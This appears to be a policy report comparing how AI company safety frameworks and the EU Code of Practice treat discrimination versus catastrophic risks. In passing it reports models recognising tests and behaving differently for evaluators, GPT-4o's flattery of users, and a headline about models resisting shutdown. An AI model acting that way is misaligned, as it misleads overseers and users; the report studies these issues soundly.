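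A good argument for reserving thresholds for harms that nobody can undo is that developers can fix a biased model after the first complaints but may get no second chance after a pandemic. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, recommends setting thresholds in advance where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that are frequent and spread rapidly, it prioritises prompt response and containment.

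That division of labour works only if someone notices the frequent harms and responds to them, but rejected job applicants often can't tell that a model was biased.

Irreversibility and scale also don't fully explain the companies' lists. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds for risks that are "significant" but not severe, including one for CBRN attacks. This extended the policy to less harmful weapons attacks without adding any rights harm of similar size. Google may add lower thresholds for other risks later.

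*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) identifies NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions among the published frameworks. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere may have included this because it sells mainly to businesses, which could face discrimination claims over how they use its models.

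NVIDIA's rule is strong evidence that a company can write a trigger for discrimination. However, a mandatory review is weaker than a promise to hold a model back. Covering more harms also does not make a framework strong. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework the lowest score of the twelve, 8%.

### Why OpenAI dropped manipulation and Google added it

Companies disagree most about manipulation, which is both a large-scale danger and a harm to rights. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). Its highest persuasion threshold described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

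OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

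The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society would have to respond to many forms of persuasion, but he didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The old threshold also described something much more dangerous than ordinary political advertising. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could presumably cause severe harm by OpenAI's own definition.

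Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. When Axios asked what Google was doing about the danger, a company representative said it had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

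Google DeepMind (2026) described the method in March. Researchers measured participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received material without AI, another used a model not explicitly told to steer them, and the third used a model that was. The researchers then measured attitudes again and checked whether participants acted differently. They studied both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to.

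Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach it, because manipulation does harm more slowly than some other misuse and society can defend itself. OpenAI also emphasised responses outside the model. Both companies therefore had some doubts about treating manipulation like a weapon, but Google kept a provisional threshold while OpenAI dropped its own.

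The EU brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. The Code made it a compulsory risk in July 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it as a systemic risk. OpenAI published the document in May 2026 to explain its compliance with the Code and SB 53. It sets out three capability tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document is a public summary, so the fuller framework that the AI Office receives may contain the measurable tiers the Code calls for.

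### Where companies deal with rights harms

OpenAI's governance framework limits its current list of systemic risks to the Code's four compulsory ones. Google first considers "a wide range of risks", but its framework covers only CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and automated research and misalignment. Both companies signed the Code, and their frameworks are the clearest sign so far of how signatories use their discretion over whether to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The frameworks are not conclusive, because a company could still identify a rights risk when it assesses a particular model.

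Companies mostly deal with rights harms in other documents. Anthropic leaves concerns outside its catastrophic risk policy to its usage policy and research on societal impacts. Google refers to its AI Principles and wider responsibility practices.

A usage policy sets rules for customers. It may forbid them to use a model for unlawful discrimination or to make sexual images of children, and the company can close the account of anyone who does. This helps against deliberate abuse, but much less when an employer buys a screening tool without knowing that the underlying model is biased.

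Model behaviour documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a company wants its models to act. A company can include treating people fairly in such a document and train its models accordingly, but the document doesn't usually set a failure rate at which the company must withhold a model.

Companies publish reports called system cards with new models, and these often include results from tests for bias and child safety. One common bias test, BBQ, gives a model short passages about people from different social groups and asks questions about them. Sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. Developers can compare the score with those of earlier models, but the six companies' frameworks do not attach any consequence to it.

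Suppose a Google model did badly on tests for both biological weapons and bias. If the biological result showed that the model had reached a critical threshold, staff would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The responsible governance body would have to approve the safety case before an external release. The framework requires none of this for the bias result. Staff could retrain the model, warn customers, or release it and publish the score. Discrimination law would still apply, and Google may have stricter launch rules, but outsiders cannot hold the company to rules it has not published.

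OpenAI gave a rare account of such a decision in May 2025, though it concerned flattery and not rights. Before OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard evaluations and trials with users looked good, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for excessive flattery. The company released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model was agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them perfectly.

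The company could therefore act without a threshold, but it acted late. Its managers had no rule for weighing the testers' concerns against good product results. Millions of users could also easily spot flattery, whereas biased hiring recommendations might have stayed in use much longer.

### From company frameworks to law

The fourth explanation for the uneven rules is that lawmakers copied the companies, and the sequence of events gives it some support. In July 2023, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for biological and cyber risks and for societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The safety frameworks that followed covered weapons and cyber risks but not bias.

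METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea for these frameworks in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted such policies later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Anthropic (2026), its policy encouraged the other two to adopt similar ones.

Governments also pushed for company safety policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

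The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks were severe. Cohere later included discriminatory outcomes, but most other signatories kept to the categories of the 2023 frameworks. The governments at Seoul thus endorsed the frameworks' method without requiring companies to exclude rights harms.

American states then wrote this method into law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as influential, but SB 53's legislative findings also mention the companies' existing frameworks, so the evidence that lawmakers copied the form of these documents is strong.

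The evidence that SB 53 and the Code copied their lists of harms from company policies is weaker, because the lists differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research. SB 53 does not list this as a separate catastrophic risk, and the Code mentions self-improvement only as part of loss of control. When the Code made manipulation a compulsory risk category, none of the three companies had a threshold for it. SB 53 also covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold in Anthropic's main policy.

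California's legislators could also have taken their categories from a government document. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined the most dangerous general-purpose models by three abilities: making CBRN weapons much easier to create, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These are close to the three forms of incident in SB 53. The order came a month after Anthropic published its first policy and before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs.

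The history of the EU Code gives more support to the idea that the companies' categories were copied. The AI Act directs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, and the Code cites such approaches as one basis for its four specified risks. But Recital 110 of the Act, which summarises the risks those approaches had identified, includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. Much of its wording resembles the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. The Code's drafters therefore had an official international list that included harms to rights. Early drafts of the Code also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final list was closer to the companies' lists.

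This could still have been the drafters' own judgement. Many experts worked on several of the documents that shaped the field. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley. The report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake, who also helped lead the Code's drafting, among its advisers. It lists Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group on frontier AI that California's governor convened before SB 53, among its informal reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR's fellow evaluators took part in the same discussions.

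Shared expertise helps explain why weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear on almost every list, but it explains less well why discrimination does not. Bengio and colleagues still covered bias and privacy in the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 while experts were drafting the Code. They removed both from the second edition in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement a new United Nations panel with a broader remit.

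Since the laws passed, they have also influenced how company safety policies are written. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code, and also on company practice and SB 53. A company using it always assesses the Code's four compulsory risks and applies criteria to decide which others to assess. The initial review includes fundamental rights, but the company could leave out discrimination at the next step, as the Code allows.

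Anthropic and OpenAI have both written compliance documents separate from their safety policies. Anthropic's document for SB 53 covers cyber offence, and OpenAI's document for the Code and SB 53 covers manipulation. Each company extended its published commitments to a harm its main policy had left out, once a law or code called for it. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a threshold for discrimination, and OpenAI's document does not contain one.

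## How discrimination left the required list while the EU code was drafted

Large-scale discrimination was on the required list of risks in the first two drafts of the EU Code. The experts leading the drafting removed it in the third draft, in March 2025, and did not put it back in the final text that July. They said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other laws dealt better with some of the rest. Digital rights groups disputed both reasons, and several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act said the experts had misread it.

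### Four versions of the list

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups that drafted the rules for the most advanced models. Later accounts differ on whether considering discrimination became optional in the second draft or the third, but the drafts themselves show it was the third.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Privacy loss, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
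|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Signatories may add large-scale privacy loss; the treatment of sexual images is an open question |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory, except for deliberate misuse | Signatories must consider them |
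| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Signatories consider it "as appropriate" | Signatories consider them "as appropriate" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider it when they list possible risks | Signatories must consider them when they list possible risks |

The first draft of the Code, which the EU AI Office published, covered discrimination in a single line about "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The chairs gave no specific reason for including it. At this stage they were asking about a longer list, including which risks they should add first. They also asked readers what should make a risk systemic and how the Code should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who had not consented. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose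 AI*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the source for the draft's date.

Participants had two weeks to reply. The EU AI Office's survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed 500 characters per answer about the list of systemic risks and 2,000 per answer about copyright or transparency.

The EU AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the list but narrowed it to discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies. Examples included the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions and a model passing illegal patterns on to many products built on it. Because the entry excluded intentional misuse, it would have covered a model that, unprompted, rejected large numbers of tenants of a certain religion, but not a landlord who told a model to do so.

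The second draft also set out the criteria behind the list. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Others were practical. The risk had to be recognised in major international frameworks, model developers had to be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work had to show that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. The chairs used these criteria to choose five risks, including discrimination, so in December 2024 they seem to have thought that it was sufficiently tied to advanced models and that developers could test for it.

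That inference needs some caution. The chairs had only three weeks between the end of the survey and the second draft, and they warned that they might not yet have reached some of the unchanged passages. But they had at least looked at the entry on discrimination, because they rewrote it.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. They also dropped the practical criteria, saying they could change and might depend on each signatory's situation. Signatories now had to set measurable risk tiers only for the four remaining compulsory risks, so they no longer had to define a level at which discrimination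 became unacceptable, as the second draft would have required.

A note under the list in the EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chairs "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws would address them better. The note credits participants' feedback for a much smaller change, the return of the name "loss of control", but mentions no feedback about discrimination.

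The chairs' note on the new appendix referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate", so "optional" is a fair description of how they expected it to work. The code's wording was slightly stricter. A signatory had to select another systemic risk for assessment if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

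Discrimination was the only harm dropped from the required list. Privacy loss and sexual images were never on it, though the second draft had committed signatories to considering them.

### Is discrimination "specific to high-impact capabilities"?

The wording of Article 3(65) supports the chairs' reading. Under the definition, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and reach is only one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. A widespread risk that isn't specific to those capabilities therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

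A week after the third draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published a detailed reply. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the chairs' approach as a two-stage test. A model must first be advanced enough to count as having systemic risk, and each risk must then result from the capabilities that set the model apart. CDT objected to the second stage because the most advanced models are likely to become the basis for a wide range of products, so they can greatly amplify an old problem such as bias. It pointed out that under the Act itself, systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

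CDT can't remove the second stage altogether, because the definition requires some link to capabilities, but it can argue about how close that link must be. "Specific to" might mean that only the most advanced models cause the harm, which would exclude nearly all discrimination. It might instead mean that the harm takes a distinct form or reaches a new level with those models, which would leave room for some discrimination.

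The chairs' reading is also hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on which models count as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model whose training used less computing power than the threshold if its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. The criteria include how many people and businesses use the model. If systemic risks could come only from frontier capabilities, the developer of a model designated for its reach might have to assess systemic risks even though the model had none.

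Recital 110 also supports the critics, though less than they suggested. Its examples of systemic risks include the spread of "discriminatory content", while it lists harmful bias only among the dangers that international approaches have identified. The drafters therefore had good reason to consider bias, but the recital did not oblige them to put it on the required list.

CDT also argued that some discrimination meets the chairs' own test. It cited research showing that larger language models processed African American English better but could also show more bias against it. This is good evidence that bias does not automatically fade as models improve, but it does not prove that bias is specific to the most advanced models, because smaller ones can also be biased.

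The same doubt applies to manipulation, which the chairs kept. Their definition in the third draft included large-scale fraud, and fraudsters don't need the best model. The chairs could answer that advanced models manipulate people in new ways, particularly over the long conversations that the definition emphasised. But if a familiar harm qualifies because it gets worse or takes a new form as models improve, some kinds of discrimination should qualify too.

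The Act's wording supports asking for a link to capabilities, but it doesn't require leaving discrimination off the list. The code's second draft applied the same definition and still kept a narrow entry for large-scale illegal discrimination. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "specific to" means.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

The chairs' other reason was that some of the excluded risks belonged elsewhere, and they named four laws. CDT went through them and found gaps in each:

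- AI Act: the strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a product built on an advanced model may not be one. A chatbot that gives career advice might escape them even if it steered women towards lower-paid jobs.
- General Data Protection Regulation: regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law, and developers largely judge for themselves which safeguards they need.
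- Digital Services Act: the duty to assess risks to rights applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer has that duty only if it also runs such a service.
- Digital Markets Act: this law regulates a few dominant companies and contains no duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

Even the rules on high-risk systems may not reach bias in the underlying model. A company that sells hiring software must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate information. It usually can't retrain a model it rents from someone else. Under the third draft, the model's developer had to document how it looked for bias in its data, but did not have to share that documentation with the software company. CDT concluded that the Code would leave downstream companies entirely responsible for finding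 and reducing risks to rights.

Neither the chairs' note nor CDT's reply discusses ordinary equality law, which lets a rejected job applicant sue the employer but doesn't require the model's developer to test anything before release. Criminal law leaves a similar gap for weapons and hacking, since it punishes the attacker. So the existence of other laws can't by itself explain why developers must assess the risks of weapons and hacking but not of discrimination.

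A better argument for the chairs' position is that discrimination usually involves a lawful business that regulators can reach. An employer knows which jobs it is filling and can check its own decisions, whereas only the developer is in a position to stop a terrorist from using a model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, answered this kind of argument by comparing models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle model built around them. The comparison works well for prejudice that a model has learned from its training data, because thousands of products inherit the same fault, but less well for bias from an employer's choice of criteria, which no test of the model alone would find.

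### The letters to the Commission

On 25 March 2025, the press reported a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen from eight people who had negotiated the AI Act. They included Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, Carme Artigas, who represented the Council during Spain's presidency, and current or former members of Parliament from four political groups. The eight objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become entirely voluntary, and said the negotiators had never intended this.

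The lawmakers argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models count as having systemic risk with the question of which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether it counts. Once it does, its developer must assess all the systemic risks the Act mentions, including those to fundamental rights. The lawmakers also objected on constitutional grounds that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of an EU law, so a code of practice cannot narrow them. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

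The signatories had inside knowledge of the negotiations and came from parties that often disagree about regulation, so their letter is good evidence that an important group of negotiators had expected the Act to protect rights in this way. It is weaker evidence of what the Act means, because courts give little weight to lawmakers' later statements about a text, and these eight could not speak for every member of Parliament or every government that had approved it. The phrase "entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement, because the draft still contained a conditional duty.

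A second letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), came from signatories including the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the free expression group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office and several individual researchers. They wrote that the third draft had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures, and asked for all three to be added to the list of types of systemic risk.

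Their main practical concern was that developers would select risks instead of looking for them. Outside evaluators would then examine only the risks a developer had selected, and nobody would be responsible for catching those it had missed. Companies that built products on a model might also struggle to get information about risks its developer had not selected.

The signatories also quoted the January 2025 edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which counted intimate images, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs and privacy violations among the "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI. Two months after the report appeared, Bengio and his fellow chairs published a draft that left all of these harms off the required list. The two positions are compatible, since a harm can be well established without being specific to the most advanced models, but doubt that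 the harms were real could not have been the chairs' reason for leaving them out.

Not every critic wanted a longer compulsory list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a community article on the model-hosting company's website, argued that the draft enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while reducing transparency overall.

### What the final text restored

The chairs changed the treatment of rights again in the final text. Under the third draft, signatories started with the four compulsory risks and looked for others where this seemed appropriate. Every signatory now starts by listing possible risks of five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights.

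The chairs made several other additions to the final text, which vice-chair Alexander Zacherl reproduces in *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition. They added serious infringement of fundamental rights to the sources of systemic risk, and gave disregard for those rights as an example of a model being misaligned with human values. They also added a model's reach to the characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, which partly addressed CDT's argument about scale.

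But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and the code kept the condition that critics had attacked, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore still leave out its model's bias by arguing that the bias does not meet this condition, no matter how wide the model's reach.

The numbering of the appendices makes the change look bigger than it was. In the third draft, Appendix 1.1 contained the four compulsory risks. In the final text, it contains the five broad types, and the compulsory risks are in Appendix 1.4. The civil society groups had asked for rights and sexual images to be added to the list of types, and the chairs added them, but being on that list no longer made an assessment compulsory.

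The final text met some of the critics' demands. It restored a duty to look for risks to rights, which had been the groups' main practical concern, but it did not give discrimination the fixed limits and outside checks that CDT had wanted. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), published by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes a new procedure in which signatories "must identify" potential systemic risks, drawing on types that include fundamental rights. That description is accurate for the first step, and it is more favourable than the critics' descriptions of the March draft.

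The chairs still held their earlier view of the law. In a statement published with the final text, they called a link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were partly concerned about the number of companies covered, because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the computing threshold.

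### What the drafting record reveals about the cause

The drafts offer little evidence that the chairs removed discrimination from the required list because developers could not measure it. The chairs kept it in December 2024, when one of their criteria was that a risk could be assessed, and removed both discrimination and that criterion in March 2025. They reported feedback that measurable tiers might not suit every risk, but this doesn't explain the removal, because they could have kept discrimination compulsory and made the tiers optional for it.

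Better evidence that the chairs borrowed from companies comes from an explainer they published with the third draft, which the civil society groups quoted. According to the groups, the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The groups replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the groups quoted the explainer fairly, the chairs deliberately built on company practice. They may have meant to adopt only the companies' method, since they kept manipulation on the required list even though most company frameworks did not cover it.

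Legal advice is another possible cause. The AI Office, which advised the chairs on the law, warned in a note in the second draft that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that did not sign the Code, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines. The office did not ask for a shorter list in the note, but the note shows that it had concerns about the list before discrimination was removed.

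The chairs also received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the opening statement that the EU AI Office published with the third draft. They held workshops with model developers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament. The civil society groups feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign, but gave no evidence of a specific request.

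Outsiders can't check this against the responses, because the AI Office promised participants confidentiality. The public doesn't know how many of the 336 responses asked the chairs to remove discrimination, or whether any such requests came mainly from companies. The public also doesn't know what the chairs discussed in private. In their final statement, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but didn't explain which of these had affected the list.

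The evidence for the critics' influence has the same limits. The chairs strengthened the rights provisions after the two letters, and some of the changes closely match what the signatories asked for. Given the timing, the objections as a whole likely had some effect, but the record can't show whether any single letter, company or lobbyist changed the text.

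## Are harms to rights harder to measure?

According to the measurability explanation, lawmakers impose binding duties for risks that developers can test for and leave the rest to judgement. A binding duty needs a trigger, a fact about the model that a regulator can check and that obliges the company to act. A company can test before release whether its model helps people do dangerous laboratory work. But whether the model discriminates depends on who uses it, on whom, and for what decision, and the developer knows little of this at release.

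Tests for catastrophic risk are less conclusive than this explanation suggests. Widely used public benchmarks also contain far more questions about bias than about loss of control, which must be assessed under the Code.

### Why regulators prefer risks they can count

The law professor Margot Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes most AI laws as risk regulation, an approach governments also use for the environment, medicine and product safety. Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would cause. Harms that people can quantify this way often take precedence over those they can't. A regulator can set an acceptable level for a toxic chemical and measure whether a site exceeds it, but it is much harder to check whether a developer has made an AI system "fair".

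Discrimination is hard to measure partly because people disagree about what it is. Kaminski contrasts the view that the law should treat everyone the same with the view that identical treatment can itself be unequal, because groups start from different positions. A system can pass a test based on one view and fail a test based on the other, and more testing won't settle which view is right. Investigators can also count only some privacy harms, such as cases of identity theft, and not others, such as losses of dignity or autonomy.

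Almada and Petit (2025) warn in *The EU AI Act* that the Act's combination of two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Product safety law typically requires a manufacturer to show before sale that a product meets a technical standard, such as a limit on how hot a kettle's handle gets. In a rights case, a court often weighs one person's interest against someone else's in particular circumstances, so nobody can certify in advance that every refusal of a loan will be justified.

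*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the Act's risk-based approach to the EU's existing scheme for product health and safety, which the negotiators kept throughout the legislative process. Almada and Petit discuss path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep using the tools they already have. Regulators used to certifying products may find a dangerous capability more familiar than a violation of equality.

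EU lawmakers put fundamental rights into the AI Act, a product safety law, despite the poor fit. The Act gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems duties to protect these rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to them. These provisions suggest that rights are not too hard to measure for this kind of law.

Kaminski's argument also applies to catastrophic risk, because rare disasters are hard to quantify too. She cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not calculate their probability. A regulator that strongly prefers harms it can quantify should therefore also be reluctant to regulate AI-assisted terrorism.

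Numbers can also hide policy decisions. American regulators used a conversion factor of one hundred to judge from animal studies how much of a carcinogen in food was safe for people. Kaminski notes that the factor looked like a scientific finding but was a choice about how cautious to be. Regulators and companies make similar choices when they turn the results of AI tests into rules.

### How an uplift trial works

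An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something they would otherwise find difficult. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group access to the model, and set both the same task. They then divide the success rate of the group with the model by that of the other group. A ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better just because its members were more skilled.

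*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. All could search the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

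The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

However, participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

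The trial's result was imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Developers have also released much stronger models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

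A computer-based study is cheaper to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with 10 people without scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific backgrounds who could program. It used eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Such a study can test knowledge, reasoning and coding, but not whether someone can carry out a procedure by hand. Hong and colleagues say models have outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but AI gave their own participants at most modest help in the laboratory.

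### The judgement between a result and a threshold

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could "significantly" help novices, and it had the result of the laboratory trial. It would have to decide whether a ratio of 1.42 was significant, but Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. It would also have to decide whether to act on the best estimate or the top of the range, and whether novices were the right people to test. A model that does little for beginners might help trained scientists much more, because they can spot its mistakes.

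Even a precise ratio would not be enough to tell how dangerous the model was. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and a successful attack would kill a million people. Under the formula that Kaminski describes, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 a year. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely, it would add 420 expected deaths a year, and at 2.62 times it would add 1,620. But if the chance of success without AI were 1 in 10 million, the same ratio of 1.42 would add only about four. These inputs are invented, and a trial can't supply the real ones. The laboratory trial measured success on separate tasks, not how many people would attempt an attack or their chance of completing one.

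Companies therefore often act while they are still uncertain about a risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. That precaution is sensible when a mistake could do so much harm, but the companies took it without a measurement that crossed a clear threshold.

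The same precaution would be much more demanding if applied to discrimination. A company can rarely rule out that some employer will use its model in a biased way, so a rule triggered by doubt would apply to almost every model. This is a reason to treat the two harms differently, but it depends on their severity and how often a precaution would apply, not on whether one of them is measurable.

The companies' own policies also leave room for judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers they assessed below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Testing has become less dependable too, because models now more often recognise when they are in a test, as Bengio and colleagues note, and so may behave safely for evaluators but differently after release.

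### A numerical trigger for discrimination

US employment law has had a numerical test for possible discrimination since 1978, when federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their guidelines on hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage.

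Suppose an employer's AI screening tool selects 48 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 0.625, which is below the 0.8 threshold and would count as evidence of adverse impact. It would not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer could still try to show that its criteria were job-related and necessary.

A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty about the ratio. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/48 − 1/100), or about 0.185, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.90. The interval excludes 1, which is good evidence of a real difference between the groups, but it includes 0.8, so the true ratio could be within the permitted range. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.56 to 0.70, which would remove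 most of the doubt.

This hiring ratio is much more precise than the main result of the laboratory trial, even though the groups are of similar size. The trial's interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because only nine people completed the core tasks, whereas the employer selected 78. A large employer can also collect more data in the ordinary course of business, so its records can measure unequal selection quite well.

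The rule's cut-off of 0.8 is a policy choice, like the chemical regulators' factor of one hundred, and no statistical theory makes it the boundary between fair and unfair. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not matter if it is based on very few people.

The ratio also does not determine how an employer should correct the problem. The employer in the example could reach four-fifths by selecting nine more people from the second group, since 39 ÷ 48 is about 0.81. But if the groups were defined by race or sex, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 would forbid the employer to do this by lowering that group's passing score on an employment test. American law therefore contains both views of discrimination that Kaminski describes, one in the test for adverse impact and the other in the limits on how employers can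 respond to it.

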